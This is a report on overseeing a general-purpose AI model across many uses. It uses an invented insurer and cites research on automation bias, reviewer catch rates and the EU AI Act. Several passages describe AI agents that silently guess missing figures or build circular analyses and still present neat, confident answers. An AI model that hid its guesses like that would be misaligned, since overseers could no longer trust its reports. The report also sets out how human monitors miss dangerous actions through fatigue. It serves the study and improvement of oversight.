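# Overseeing a general-purpose AI model across many uses with few domain experts

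## General-purpose models, their many uses and the firm that answers for them

A general-purpose AI model is one that people can instruct to do many different tasks, without it having been built for each one. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are well-known examples. A firm that pays for access to one can start using it in the same week to summarise contracts, answer customers' letters, write software and draft tax advice.

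Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for some uses, and firms rely on it for many more. In practice, it often means that someone reads the model's output and judges whether it is right, which takes knowledge of the subject. Few firms employ people with that knowledge in every field where they can now use a model.

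### One task or any task

Until a few years ago, most of the AI that organisations used was narrow. Developers built and tested each model for a single task, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same face or estimating how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that building such a model produced much of the evidence about its safety. Developers had to define the task, collect examples with the right answers attached, train the model to bring its answers closer to those, and count the remaining errors. They could count errors separately for men and women or for different ethnic groups. A second organisation that used a model for the same task could also learn from the first one's findings. None of this guaranteed a safe model, and Relins and Birks cite failures in criminal justice. But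 the work needed good data and specialist engineers, so new systems arrived slowly enough for auditors and regulators to have a chance of keeping up.

Developers train a general-purpose model on billions of documents to capture the statistical structure of language, without a defined task in mind. The model gains the ability to translate, summarise, classify and write code from this training, so nobody has to engineer each ability separately. An organisation can then put the model to a new use by writing a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language. Adding a use takes about as much work as writing the prompt. Relins and Birks, who write about policing, give the example of an officer who can prompt the same model to draft an email, summarise a witness statement or sort reports about people at risk.

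People can write a prompt without deciding what a right answer would look like, and much of what these models produce has no single right answer. A summary of a long file can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, by leaving out the one fact that mattered or giving too much space to a minor one. Any error rate for such summaries depends on who marks them and by what standard. A result from one organisation is therefore weak evidence about another, whose files and readers differ. Relins and Birks conclude that each deployment has to generate its own evidence while already in operation.

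That conclusion is too strong for some uses. If an insurer has a general-purpose model read policy numbers off scanned forms, it can check a few hundred answers against the forms and get a usable error rate before anyone relies on the tool, though it would have to repeat this when the developer changes the model. Relins and Birks would still class the tool as general-purpose because, in their view, every product built on the model inherits its weaknesses, however specialised the packaging. They also cite Rein (2025), who found that code which passed automatic tests was often still unfit for use. Their paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own, and the pause it recommends concerns police work. Their point about testing applies to any firm, however. Testing was part of building a narrow model, but a firm can skip it with a general-purpose model and still have a tool that appears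 to work.

### Model, product and use case

The model is the trained artefact. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions page in its online edition of the AI Act, describes a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems. A product, which the Act calls an AI system, is a model together with whatever makes it usable, such as an interface, standing instructions and perhaps a connection to the firm's files. ChatGPT is a product, and so is a claims tool that a software company sells to insurers with the same model inside. Sometimes the model does only one step in a longer chain, such as pulling names and dates out of a letter for another program to act on. Relins and Birks would treat the entire chain as general-purpose AI, because an error in that step passes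 into everything after it.

A use case is one defined purpose for which a firm uses a model, together with its users, its data and the decisions it informs. Suppose an insurer gives all its staff the same chat assistant. A claims handler uses it to compare a garage's repair estimate with photographs of the car, and a personnel officer uses it to draft a warning letter to an employee. The comparison and the letter are outputs, the individual pieces of work that the model produces in a use case. Both come from the same model and product, but mistakes in them could do different kinds of harm and would take different experts to spot, a motor engineer for the estimate and an employment lawyer for the letter. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a guide for organisations, therefore recommends setting oversight requirements for each system according to how people actually use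 it, even where two systems are technically similar.

Insurance Australia Group (IAG) had 92 use cases of generative AI in production in May 2026, up from none two years before, according to iTnews' *IAG drives AI more deeply across its operations*. About 60 percent of the company's staff encounter AI inside software from Microsoft, Google and other vendors. More than 600 certified employees, whom the company calls activators, tailor AI to particular business problems, and the company also builds larger tools that over 2,000 people use in claims, fraud and service teams. Varier's *Insurers deepen AI adoption to boost underwriting, claims, customer service* describes Indian insurers using AI in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price), claims, fraud detection, customer service and marketing. A use case that arrives in a vendor's software update may never reach anyone who would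 ask which expert could check it.

### Who builds the model and who answers for it

The developer of a model is the company that trains it. Under the AI Act, the developer is a provider, and so is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. One tool can involve several companies, as when a developer trains the model, a software company builds it into a claims product, and an insurer uses the product. The software company is a downstream provider under the European Commission's published definitions. An insurer that builds its own tool on a bought model and puts it into service under its own name is both the provider and the deployer of that tool.

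A developer can state what a narrow model is for and how well it works, but cannot list every use of a general-purpose model, let alone test each one, because customers keep inventing new uses after release. Developers deal with this partly by contract. OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for evaluating whether they are accurate and appropriate for the customer's use case. In areas that Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists as high-risk, including legal and medical advice, credit and insurance underwriting, a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before it reaches an individual who might rely on it or before anyone acts on it as a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for its accuracy. Financial regulators can also hold the customer responsible. The Monetary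 Authority of Singapore holds banks and insurers accountable even for AI that third parties built or operate, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

This division of labour makes sense because the insurer knows what decision depends on an output and the developer does not. But it makes the insurer responsible for a model it cannot inspect. A firm that uses a commercial model over the internet has no access to its inner workings, as Relins and Birks note, and a new version may behave differently from the one the firm tested. The firm can still judge the outputs, and the contracts rest on the assumption that it has somebody able to do so.

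### Domain experts, gates and switches

A domain expert is someone with enough training and practice in a field to judge whether work in it is right. Anthropic uses the term "qualified person" in a similar way, for someone who has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field and a licence where the law requires one for the activity. This expertise does not extend far beyond the field. A good underwriter is not a domain expert in employment law, and neither is an engineer who understands how language models work.

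Insurers have been hiring many such engineers. Computer Weekly's *Insurance industry AI recruitment correlates with success* reports an index by the benchmarking company Evident, in which insurers recruited 32 percent more AI specialists in a year while the sector's overall workforce shrank by 2.2 percent. The recruits can build and maintain tools, but most could not say whether a doctor's report supports a claim for a neck injury. The insurer needs someone with medical training to answer that. If it employs such a person and that person can review outputs, medicine is a staffed field for this insurer, and otherwise it is unstaffed.

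If the firm does have a reviewer, it must decide whether to put them in the loop or on the loop. A person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, while a person on the loop watches the system run by itself and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the difference by cause and effect. No decision comes out without the contribution of a person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can block or change an output that would otherwise go through. They illustrate this with two adjacent levels of an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before going ahead. If the human is away, the work stops at level 5, but at level 6 all of it goes out unread. Baum and Laux still count a compulsory sign-off as in the loop, however routine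 it has become.

People on the loop can act at different moments. One reviewer may watch payments on a live screen and stop one before it leaves. Another may read last week's letters to customers, which Baum and Laux call asynchronous oversight. This reviewer can change the instructions for next week's letters, but the customers already have the old ones. The kind of control depends on whether the review happens before the output is sent, not on how much time passes, so a reviewer can still stop a bad letter if the letters wait in a queue until Friday. A person can also set limits in advance, such as a ceiling on what the system may pay out without approval, and revise them as results come in.

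Each form of human oversight has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 work on the law, economics and security of AI data, rates human approval of every output as the strongest but slowest control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Monitoring outputs without approving each one is faster, but it depends on the monitor's alertness, which fades. The same work describes a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance, and so learns late of harm to any one customer. AI Forum New Zealand calls a similar role a "human in command".

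A person can hold any of these positions without knowing the subject. A clerk who must approve every output is in the loop by definition, even if the clerk has never studied the field. Baum and Laux state that people also need the capacity, information and authority to make their position effective.

### More fields than experts

A firm can start using a general-purpose model in new fields faster than it can gain the expertise to judge the model's work there. Starting takes a prompt and perhaps an afternoon, but judging the results takes someone with years of training and time to review them, and a new field usually needs a new person. The gap is probably widest where the firm is most tempted to use the model, since a firm with no tax adviser has more to gain from a model that answers tax questions than a firm with five. Under contracts like OpenAI's, the firm without an adviser is still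 responsible for its use of those answers.

This report uses an invented insurer to put numbers on the problem. The insurer has 100 use cases for a general-purpose model, close to IAG's 92. Its other figures are assumptions, which a real firm would replace with its own. The use cases fall into ten fields, and the insurer employs domain experts in four of them (motor claims, property claims, underwriting and fraud investigation). It has none in the other six (medicine, employment law, tax, data protection, structural engineering and translation). In those six fields, the model's tasks include summarising doctors' reports for injury claims, answering managers' questions about dismissals, commenting on surveys of cracked buildings and writing to customers in languages that nobody in the office reads. No employee is qualified to judge whether it has done this work correctly.

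The model produces 20,000 outputs a week across all its use cases. The experts have their ordinary work, and between them they can spare 40 hours a week for review. A careful check takes 12 minutes on average, which includes reading the output, opening the documents it is based on and deciding whether it is right.

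## What counts as effective human oversight

Human oversight is effective when the overseer finds the errors that matter and stops or corrects them before they do harm. The overseer needs enough knowledge of the subject to recognise an error, the information and time to look for one, the power to act on it, and a reason to use that power. Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for lacking another. For example, a tax adviser who spots a mistake in a letter but cannot stop the letter from being sent does not protect the customer.

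Official definitions tend to cover the reviewer's knowledge and authority but leave out time and incentives. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Only seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green drew three requirements from those seven. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its recommendation. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists the reviewer's time, and protection from incentives that reward speed or agreement, among the things that make a written promise of human review work in practice.

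### Hard cases

Suppose a manager in the insurer's motor department has approved 500 repair estimates this quarter and rejected none. Whether this oversight was effective depends on what the manager would have done with a bad estimate. We can't tell from the approvals alone, because all 500 estimates may have been right.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asks software developers for permission before it runs certain commands. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but Hyrax, reporting on the same announcement, describes a test that included dangerous ones. Human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while an automatic classifier stopped 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after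 they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for asking people less often, so it had an interest in the comparison, but the decline within a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue.

It makes little sense to call a reviewer effective without naming the kind of error the reviewer is there to find. An expert with ten seconds per item has the knowledge to catch many errors but only has time for some of them. A property claims expert can notice a payout with one zero too many in ten seconds, but can't discover that the model overlooked a paragraph in the surveyor's report, because that would require opening the report. At ten seconds each, the insurer's experts could sign off 14,400 outputs in their 40 weekly hours, and the firm's records would not distinguish these signatures from ones that followed a 12-minute check.

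Some overseers notice a warning sign but don't act on it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, here by browsing the web. One participant saw that the agent had not taken aquarium prices from the official website and remarked that this rather defeated the purpose, but then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The participant knew enough to see the problem and had the power to step in, but had little reason to because nobody was going to buy the tickets.

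Oversight can fail even when the people responsible have professional duties and a good deal to lose. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where losses can be large, describes a court filing that cited nonexistent cases. The lawyer who filed it missed them, and so did the trial court, which relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. Both could have looked the cases up, but perhaps neither did because the citations looked like the real ones they were used to reading. Meeting the conditions lets a person catch an error but does not guarantee that they will check for one.

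### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU AI Act turns several of these conditions into legal duties for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* deals mainly with how the provider builds the system. People must be able to oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The provider must enable the people assigned to this work to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
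- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt.

For systems that identify people remotely by biometric features such as their faces, the article also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

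The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. Financial institutions, which should include insurers, fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial law.

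Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the first substantive amendment to the Act, postponed these duties. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The two articles cover power fairly thoroughly. They are vaguer about knowledge, because "necessary competence" could mean competence in handling AI systems or competence in the subject. If an insurer trained one person in the weaknesses of language models and appointed that person overseer of everything, this would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to interpret outputs correctly. The articles cover time only if "support" includes it. Neither article sets a standard for results, so a deployer could satisfy the wording of Article 26(2) by appointing an employment lawyer and giving the lawyer a stop button,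 without ever learning what share of wrong answers the lawyer catches.

### How well people check AI

Green also examined whether people can do what oversight policies expect of them, and concluded from the research that they mostly cannot, because they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. Twenty of the 41 documents restricted only decisions made "solely" by automated means, which gives an agency a reason to add a person who approves decisions without checking them. Another 14 stressed the human's discretion to depart from the algorithm, which helps only if that person can tell when to do so. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County in the United States were an exception, and managed to override many errors made by a tool that scores families for risk. Green's evidence is mostly about predictive tools, such as this one and those that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested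 again, and it predates the spread of chatbots.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper put different kinds of score on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

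The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person lowered performance, with an effect size of 0.54. One experiment in the collection shows both effects with the same interface and the same AI accuracy of 73 percent. People sorting photographs of birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

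If this pattern carries over to the hypothetical insurer, a motor engineer who knows more than the model will improve its estimates, while a general manager who reviews its employment-law answers may make them worse by approving wrong answers and changing correct ones. That would be a strong argument against assigning oversight to whoever is free.

These findings call for caution, however, because results varied enormously between experiments and many participants were crowdworkers or students. About 85 percent of the results came from tasks in which people chose among set options. In the few tasks that involved producing something, such as text or images, the combination did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Approving or rejecting a draft is also a choice among set options, so the less favourable figure for choice tasks is probably the better guide to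 review. An average score also gives all errors equal weight, whereas a firm might reasonably accept a few more trivial mistakes if its reviewer reliably stopped the rare disastrous one.

Medical trials with newer models had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, summarises three of them. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2025 trial, it improved their decisions about patients' care, but they took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either the 2025 or the 2026 trial.

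AI agents give the reviewer more to check, because an agent can go wrong at any of dozens of steps and still deliver a neat answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants used an agent to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

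The second study tested three kinds of summary of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 percent with a text that linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. The third study tested an improved design based on the checklist. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the agent than before. The percentages are rough because each study had 12 participants and each summary was used with different tasks.

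*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a larger experiment, supports the same conclusion. In it, 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers recorded what participants looked at, did and believed. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw the evidence but misread it. A reviewer's confidence in a check is therefore poor evidence that the check worked.

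Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers supervising software agents, notes that most empirical work on oversight uses controlled and largely artificial checking tasks. Professionals who are responsible for the result might do better than the participants in those experiments.

### Automation bias among professionals

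Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Researchers can measure commission errors by counting how often people drop a correct judgment after seeing a wrong one from the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, takes this method from an earlier review. It also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical decision software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgment by 26 percent.

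A trial in Pakistan tested the effect with a chatbot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the doctors were given unaltered recommendations. The other half were given recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These scores cover all six cases, so the effect on the three with errors was probably larger.

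Long experience in the field helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The experiment shows that people who can do a task well alone may do it badly after seeing a wrong answer, but it does not show how often radiologists go wrong at work, because the researchers simulated the system and chose its error rate.

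*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work, and where such studies did find it, the evidence was much weaker. This suggests that part of the reported effect comes from participants who had no reason to care. The Pakistani trial and the mammogram experiment don't fit that explanation well, since both used doctors on medical tasks, though none of the patients were real.

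Motive and effort seem to affect how well people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. Evidence on time pressure is mixed, and its effect may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*. In experiments reported in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), people whose AI tool gave them direct answers came to rely on it more over time, and later missed even obvious errors.

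Design can reduce the bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial, with 72 doctors and a newer version of ChatGPT, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal that the researchers derived from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. So a warning about a particular case can help, but the benefit could be large or slight.

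### Checking outputs or answering for the process

In 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, argued that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. According to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, they think financial institutions should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process in which they use it, as they would have done before the technology arrived.

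The best reason for this view is that the reviewer at the end of the process controls very little. Other people chose the use case, wrote the prompt, set the deadline and decided how many outputs one person should clear in a day. They can remove a source of errors, while the reviewer can only catch errors one at a time. Green makes the related complaint that a nominal human check lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for a bad system onto a junior employee. Some errors are also too rare to attract attention on their own. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study in which AI summaries of clinical notes had invented content in 1.47 percent of cases and omissions in 3.45 percent. A reviewer who has just read 40 good summaries has little reason to suspect the next one, but whoever runs the process can see the errors add up. Relins and Birks add that checking takes the same time and expertise that the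 firm hoped to save, so a manager who wants the savings will be tempted to relax the checks.

The reason to check individual outputs is to protect the people they affect. If the insurer's model drafts a letter that wrongly refuses an injury claim, the claimant is spared only if someone reads the letter before it goes out. A process owner who studies monthly totals may never find out about that claimant. Some rules therefore require people to check individual cases, such as the two-person check in Article 14 and the review that Anthropic's usage policy requires in high-risk areas. Responsibility for a process can also be a formality, just as signing off on an output can. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a manager who is named as responsible for a system but neither understands it nor can change it.

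*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during execution because reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch errors, some of which are costly or irreversible. This makes sense for an agent that sends payments, but it requires more attention than reading a finished draft, and the people supervising are already short of time.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The officials called output checks inadequate, but such checks can still be useful. The person accountable for a process needs to know how often its outputs are wrong, and someone has to read outputs to find out. The officials are right, however, that a firm should not treat having a reviewer as proof of control. The process owner should have to show how many errors the reviewer catches.

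### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs in their queue that they spot. A firm can measure it with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs. An expert alters some outputs, mixes them into the queue, counts how many the reviewer stops, and withdraws any the reviewer misses before they reach anyone. Ordinary records aren't enough to calculate the rate because they don't include errors that everyone missed.

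Suppose the invented insurer plants 50 errors in repair estimates and its motor reviewer catches 22 of them, or 44 percent. With so few tests, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 58 percent. At 12 minutes each, the 50 checks take ten hours, a quarter of the experts' weekly review time, so the insurer would probably spread them over several months. It can then use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors the reviewer misses. If the reviewer correctly rejected 11 estimates with real errors over the same period, those 11 are about 44 percent of the total, which puts the total near 25 and the number missed near 14.

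This calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure. The 44 percent rate comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts assessed teaching videos and then judged an AI system's ratings of them, some of which the researchers had altered. The experts caught 29 percent of the altered ratings that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. A firm will overrate its reviewers if it plants only obvious errors, or if it tests only at the start of the day, given how much the Claude Code testers declined within a session.

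The firm also needs a count of false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. In *EduPanel*, the experts objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They also changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21 percent) as when it was right (17 percent). A useful test therefore records what finally happened to the output as well as whether the reviewer had doubts.

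Many firms would find it easier to count overrides, the outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes. But the override rate mixes three quantities: how often the model is wrong, how many of those errors the reviewer catches, and how many good outputs the reviewer rejects by mistake. Very different situations can produce the same 3 percent:

| Outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | Good outputs rejected | Override rate | Errors passed per 1,000 outputs |
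|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% | 0 |
| 10% | 20% | 1.1% | 3% | 80 |
| 30% | 10% | 0% | 3% | 270 |

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests, which is consistent with any of these rows. Only the test with dangerous commands showed how much people miss. A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the tool proposes, which may mean that they read plans carefully or that they often want something different.

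Few banks formally measure how well their human reviewers perform. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports a survey in which one in five banks used tools to monitor how well these controls work for generative AI. The rest rely on judgment. The banks using tools included two challenger banks and four of the six globally important banks that answered. Those four track figures such as hit rates, escalations and detected errors. If no other banks used such tools, the survey covered only about 30 banks, so the exact share means little.

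Seeding mistakes also requires an expert, who must invent ones that are plausible but certainly wrong. The insurer already has employees who can do this for motor claims, but none who can do it for employment law or structural engineering.

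## Why checking expert work takes expertise

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A person who cannot solve an equation can often test someone else's solution by putting it into the equation and seeing whether the two sides agree. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, calls this a bounded check because it takes little effort and does not involve redoing the work. Other checks are unbounded. Someone checking a formula for population growth has to decide whether growth will keep accelerating or level off, which takes roughly the competence of whoever chose the formula. Osano thinks the checker often needs more competence, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

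Some of a firm's outputs can be checked with a simple test. An employee can add up a column of figures again, look up a quotation in its source, or run a program on cases with known answers. Legal opinions, claims assessments and summaries of a building's risks have no such test. Sometimes a court ruling or a collapsed wall eventually shows that one of these was wrong, but by then the firm has acted on it.

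Easy tests also cover less than they seem to. Finding a quotation in a court's decision proves that the court wrote those words, but a later court may have overruled the decision. As Rein found with code, a program can pass its tests and still be unfit for use. Osano argues that AI is most useful for tasks that have no bounded check. This is probably true in fields where a firm has no expert, because the firm lacks judgment there. It is an overstatement for an insurer, which can save a good deal of work by having a model read policy numbers off forms.

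### Six errors in one claim

The invented insurer has experts in property claims but no structural engineer. Suppose a homeowner reports cracks in a rear wall, and an outside surveyor writes a 30-page report. The model condenses it into a one-page assessment, which recommends paying to fill the cracks and closing the claim. A property claims handler has to approve the assessment, which contains six errors.

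The handler can find three of the errors. The assessment gives the total of the £4,200 and £2,650 repair costs as £7,850, which is £1,000 too high. It quotes the surveyor as calling the damage "cosmetic", a word that isn't in the report. It also deducts the standard excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays) of £250, although the excess for subsidence under this policy is £1,000. Spotting the wrong excess takes some knowledge of insurance, which the handler has.

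Finding the remaining errors takes an engineer. One is an omission. On page 19, the surveyor noted that the house stands on clay and that a mature willow grows five metres from the cracked wall. A handler who compared the assessment with the report could see that the willow was missing, but so are hundreds of other details, because the assessment condenses 30 pages into one. An engineer knows that trees draw water from clay, which shrinks as it dries and can make foundations sink.

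The assessment also compares the depth of the foundations with a standard that its publisher has since revised. The handler could find this out by looking up the standard, but has no particular reason to doubt it. Even after looking it up, the handler would need an engineer to say whether the revision changes anything for this house.

Finally, the model concludes that the ground has stopped moving because the surveyor measured the cracks in October and again in March and they had not widened. But clay takes up water again over a wet winter, so cracks of this kind tend to hold still or close in those months and open again in summer. Most people would accept the model's conclusion, while an engineer would want readings from a whole year before closing the claim.

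Similar errors have occurred in real AI output. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) describes an AI system that ran genetic analyses on data so reduced that the results were meaningless, chose unsuitable statistical tests and mislabelled what groups of genes do. A biologist corrected it. The paper concludes that several of these errors would probably have passed as valid without that expertise.

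Training in a field seems to help people learn which facts matter. For *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of legal AI models, eight law students and eight other students read about real civil cases for two minutes each. They then described each case from memory, as if asking a legal assistant whether the claims would succeed. The law students included 86.6 percent of the details that experts had marked as key. The others included 68.1 percent, although their accounts were almost as long. The sample was small, and the students were writing accounts rather than reviewing them. Still, a reviewer who does not recognise a fact as important is unlikely to notice when it is missing.

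Experts also leave some things unchecked. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested a system that answers questions about research papers. One saw that an answer made no sense because it overlooked that two states are mutually exclusive, which an outsider would probably not have known. But only one of the ten set out to check whether the system's citations were correct. Checking citations is clerical work, so a firm may do better to have a clerk check the references and sums before an expert reads the rest.

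### Experts and non-experts as judges

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors as judges of advice about medicines. They took 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to an advice centre at Hannover Medical School in 2023 and put them to ChatGPT 3.5. The doctors then assessed ChatGPT's answers and the centre's own without being told which was which. The table shows how many answers, out of 70, each doctor thought contained a wrong fact, and how often each preferred the centre's answer.

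| Evaluator | ChatGPT answers with a wrong fact | Centre's answers with a wrong fact | Preferred the centre's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor in first year of practice | 32 | 4 | 69 |
| Doctor in fourth year of practice | 23 | 5 | 68 |
| Specialist in clinical pharmacology, 23 years | 39 | 12 | 70 |

The specialist found the most errors, but the fourth-year doctor found fewer than the first-year doctor. The first-year doctor worked partly in clinical toxicology, which is closer to the subject than general internal medicine, so familiarity with the field may have mattered more than years in medicine. This is only a guess, because the experiment had just one doctor at each level. It also had no independent answer key to show that everything the specialist objected to was wrong.

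The specialist's lead was proportionally greatest on the answers written by the centre's staff, where the specialist found 12 errors and the other evaluators found four and five. The errors they counted included some omissions, and the three mistakes that another investigator picked out as the most serious in these answers were all omissions. One answer failed to mention that taking aspirin with the blood thinner tinzaparin raises the risk of bleeding. ChatGPT's worst mistakes were cruder, such as describing Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. Current models make fewer such mistakes. If their remaining errors are more like those of the centre's staff, a specialist's advantage over a junior doctor is likely to grow.

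Expertise helped less in a data analysis test reported in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to use an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The data did not record who had left, so they needed a stand-in for that information. Without intervention, the agent built the stand-in from the same measurements it then used for the prediction. The prediction was therefore circular, and its accuracy of 90 percent or more was meaningless.

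Fifteen participants produced a working model. Eleven of the models were circular, and none of the people who built them noticed, though four were experts. Only two participants in the study noticed the flaw or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists with high expertise scores. The novices' work looked more finished than the experts'. Two novices asked the agent to check its own work and handed in complete, circular analyses. Another said of the agent's output that she could not "really pick out issues, but I will keep reading".

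The participants also reviewed a prepared analysis without AI. The text described what a negative relationship between two quantities would mean, but the figures showed practically no relationship (−0.005). Participants could have caught the mistake by comparing the sentence with the number, but none did. By contrast, 70 percent objected when they read that the analysis had left out everyone who did not use the tool under study. People seem more ready to dispute what they read than to check it against the evidence.

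Even specialists make many mistakes when checking claims in their own field. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level researchers to verify claims in AI-written research reports. Each had published in the field, proposed the research questions and chosen the reports they felt most confident about. They knew that their full payment depended on passing hidden tests, which were claims that Huang and colleagues already knew the answers to and had mixed in among the others. The specialists judged 60.8 percent of these hidden claims correctly. Verifying one claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds.

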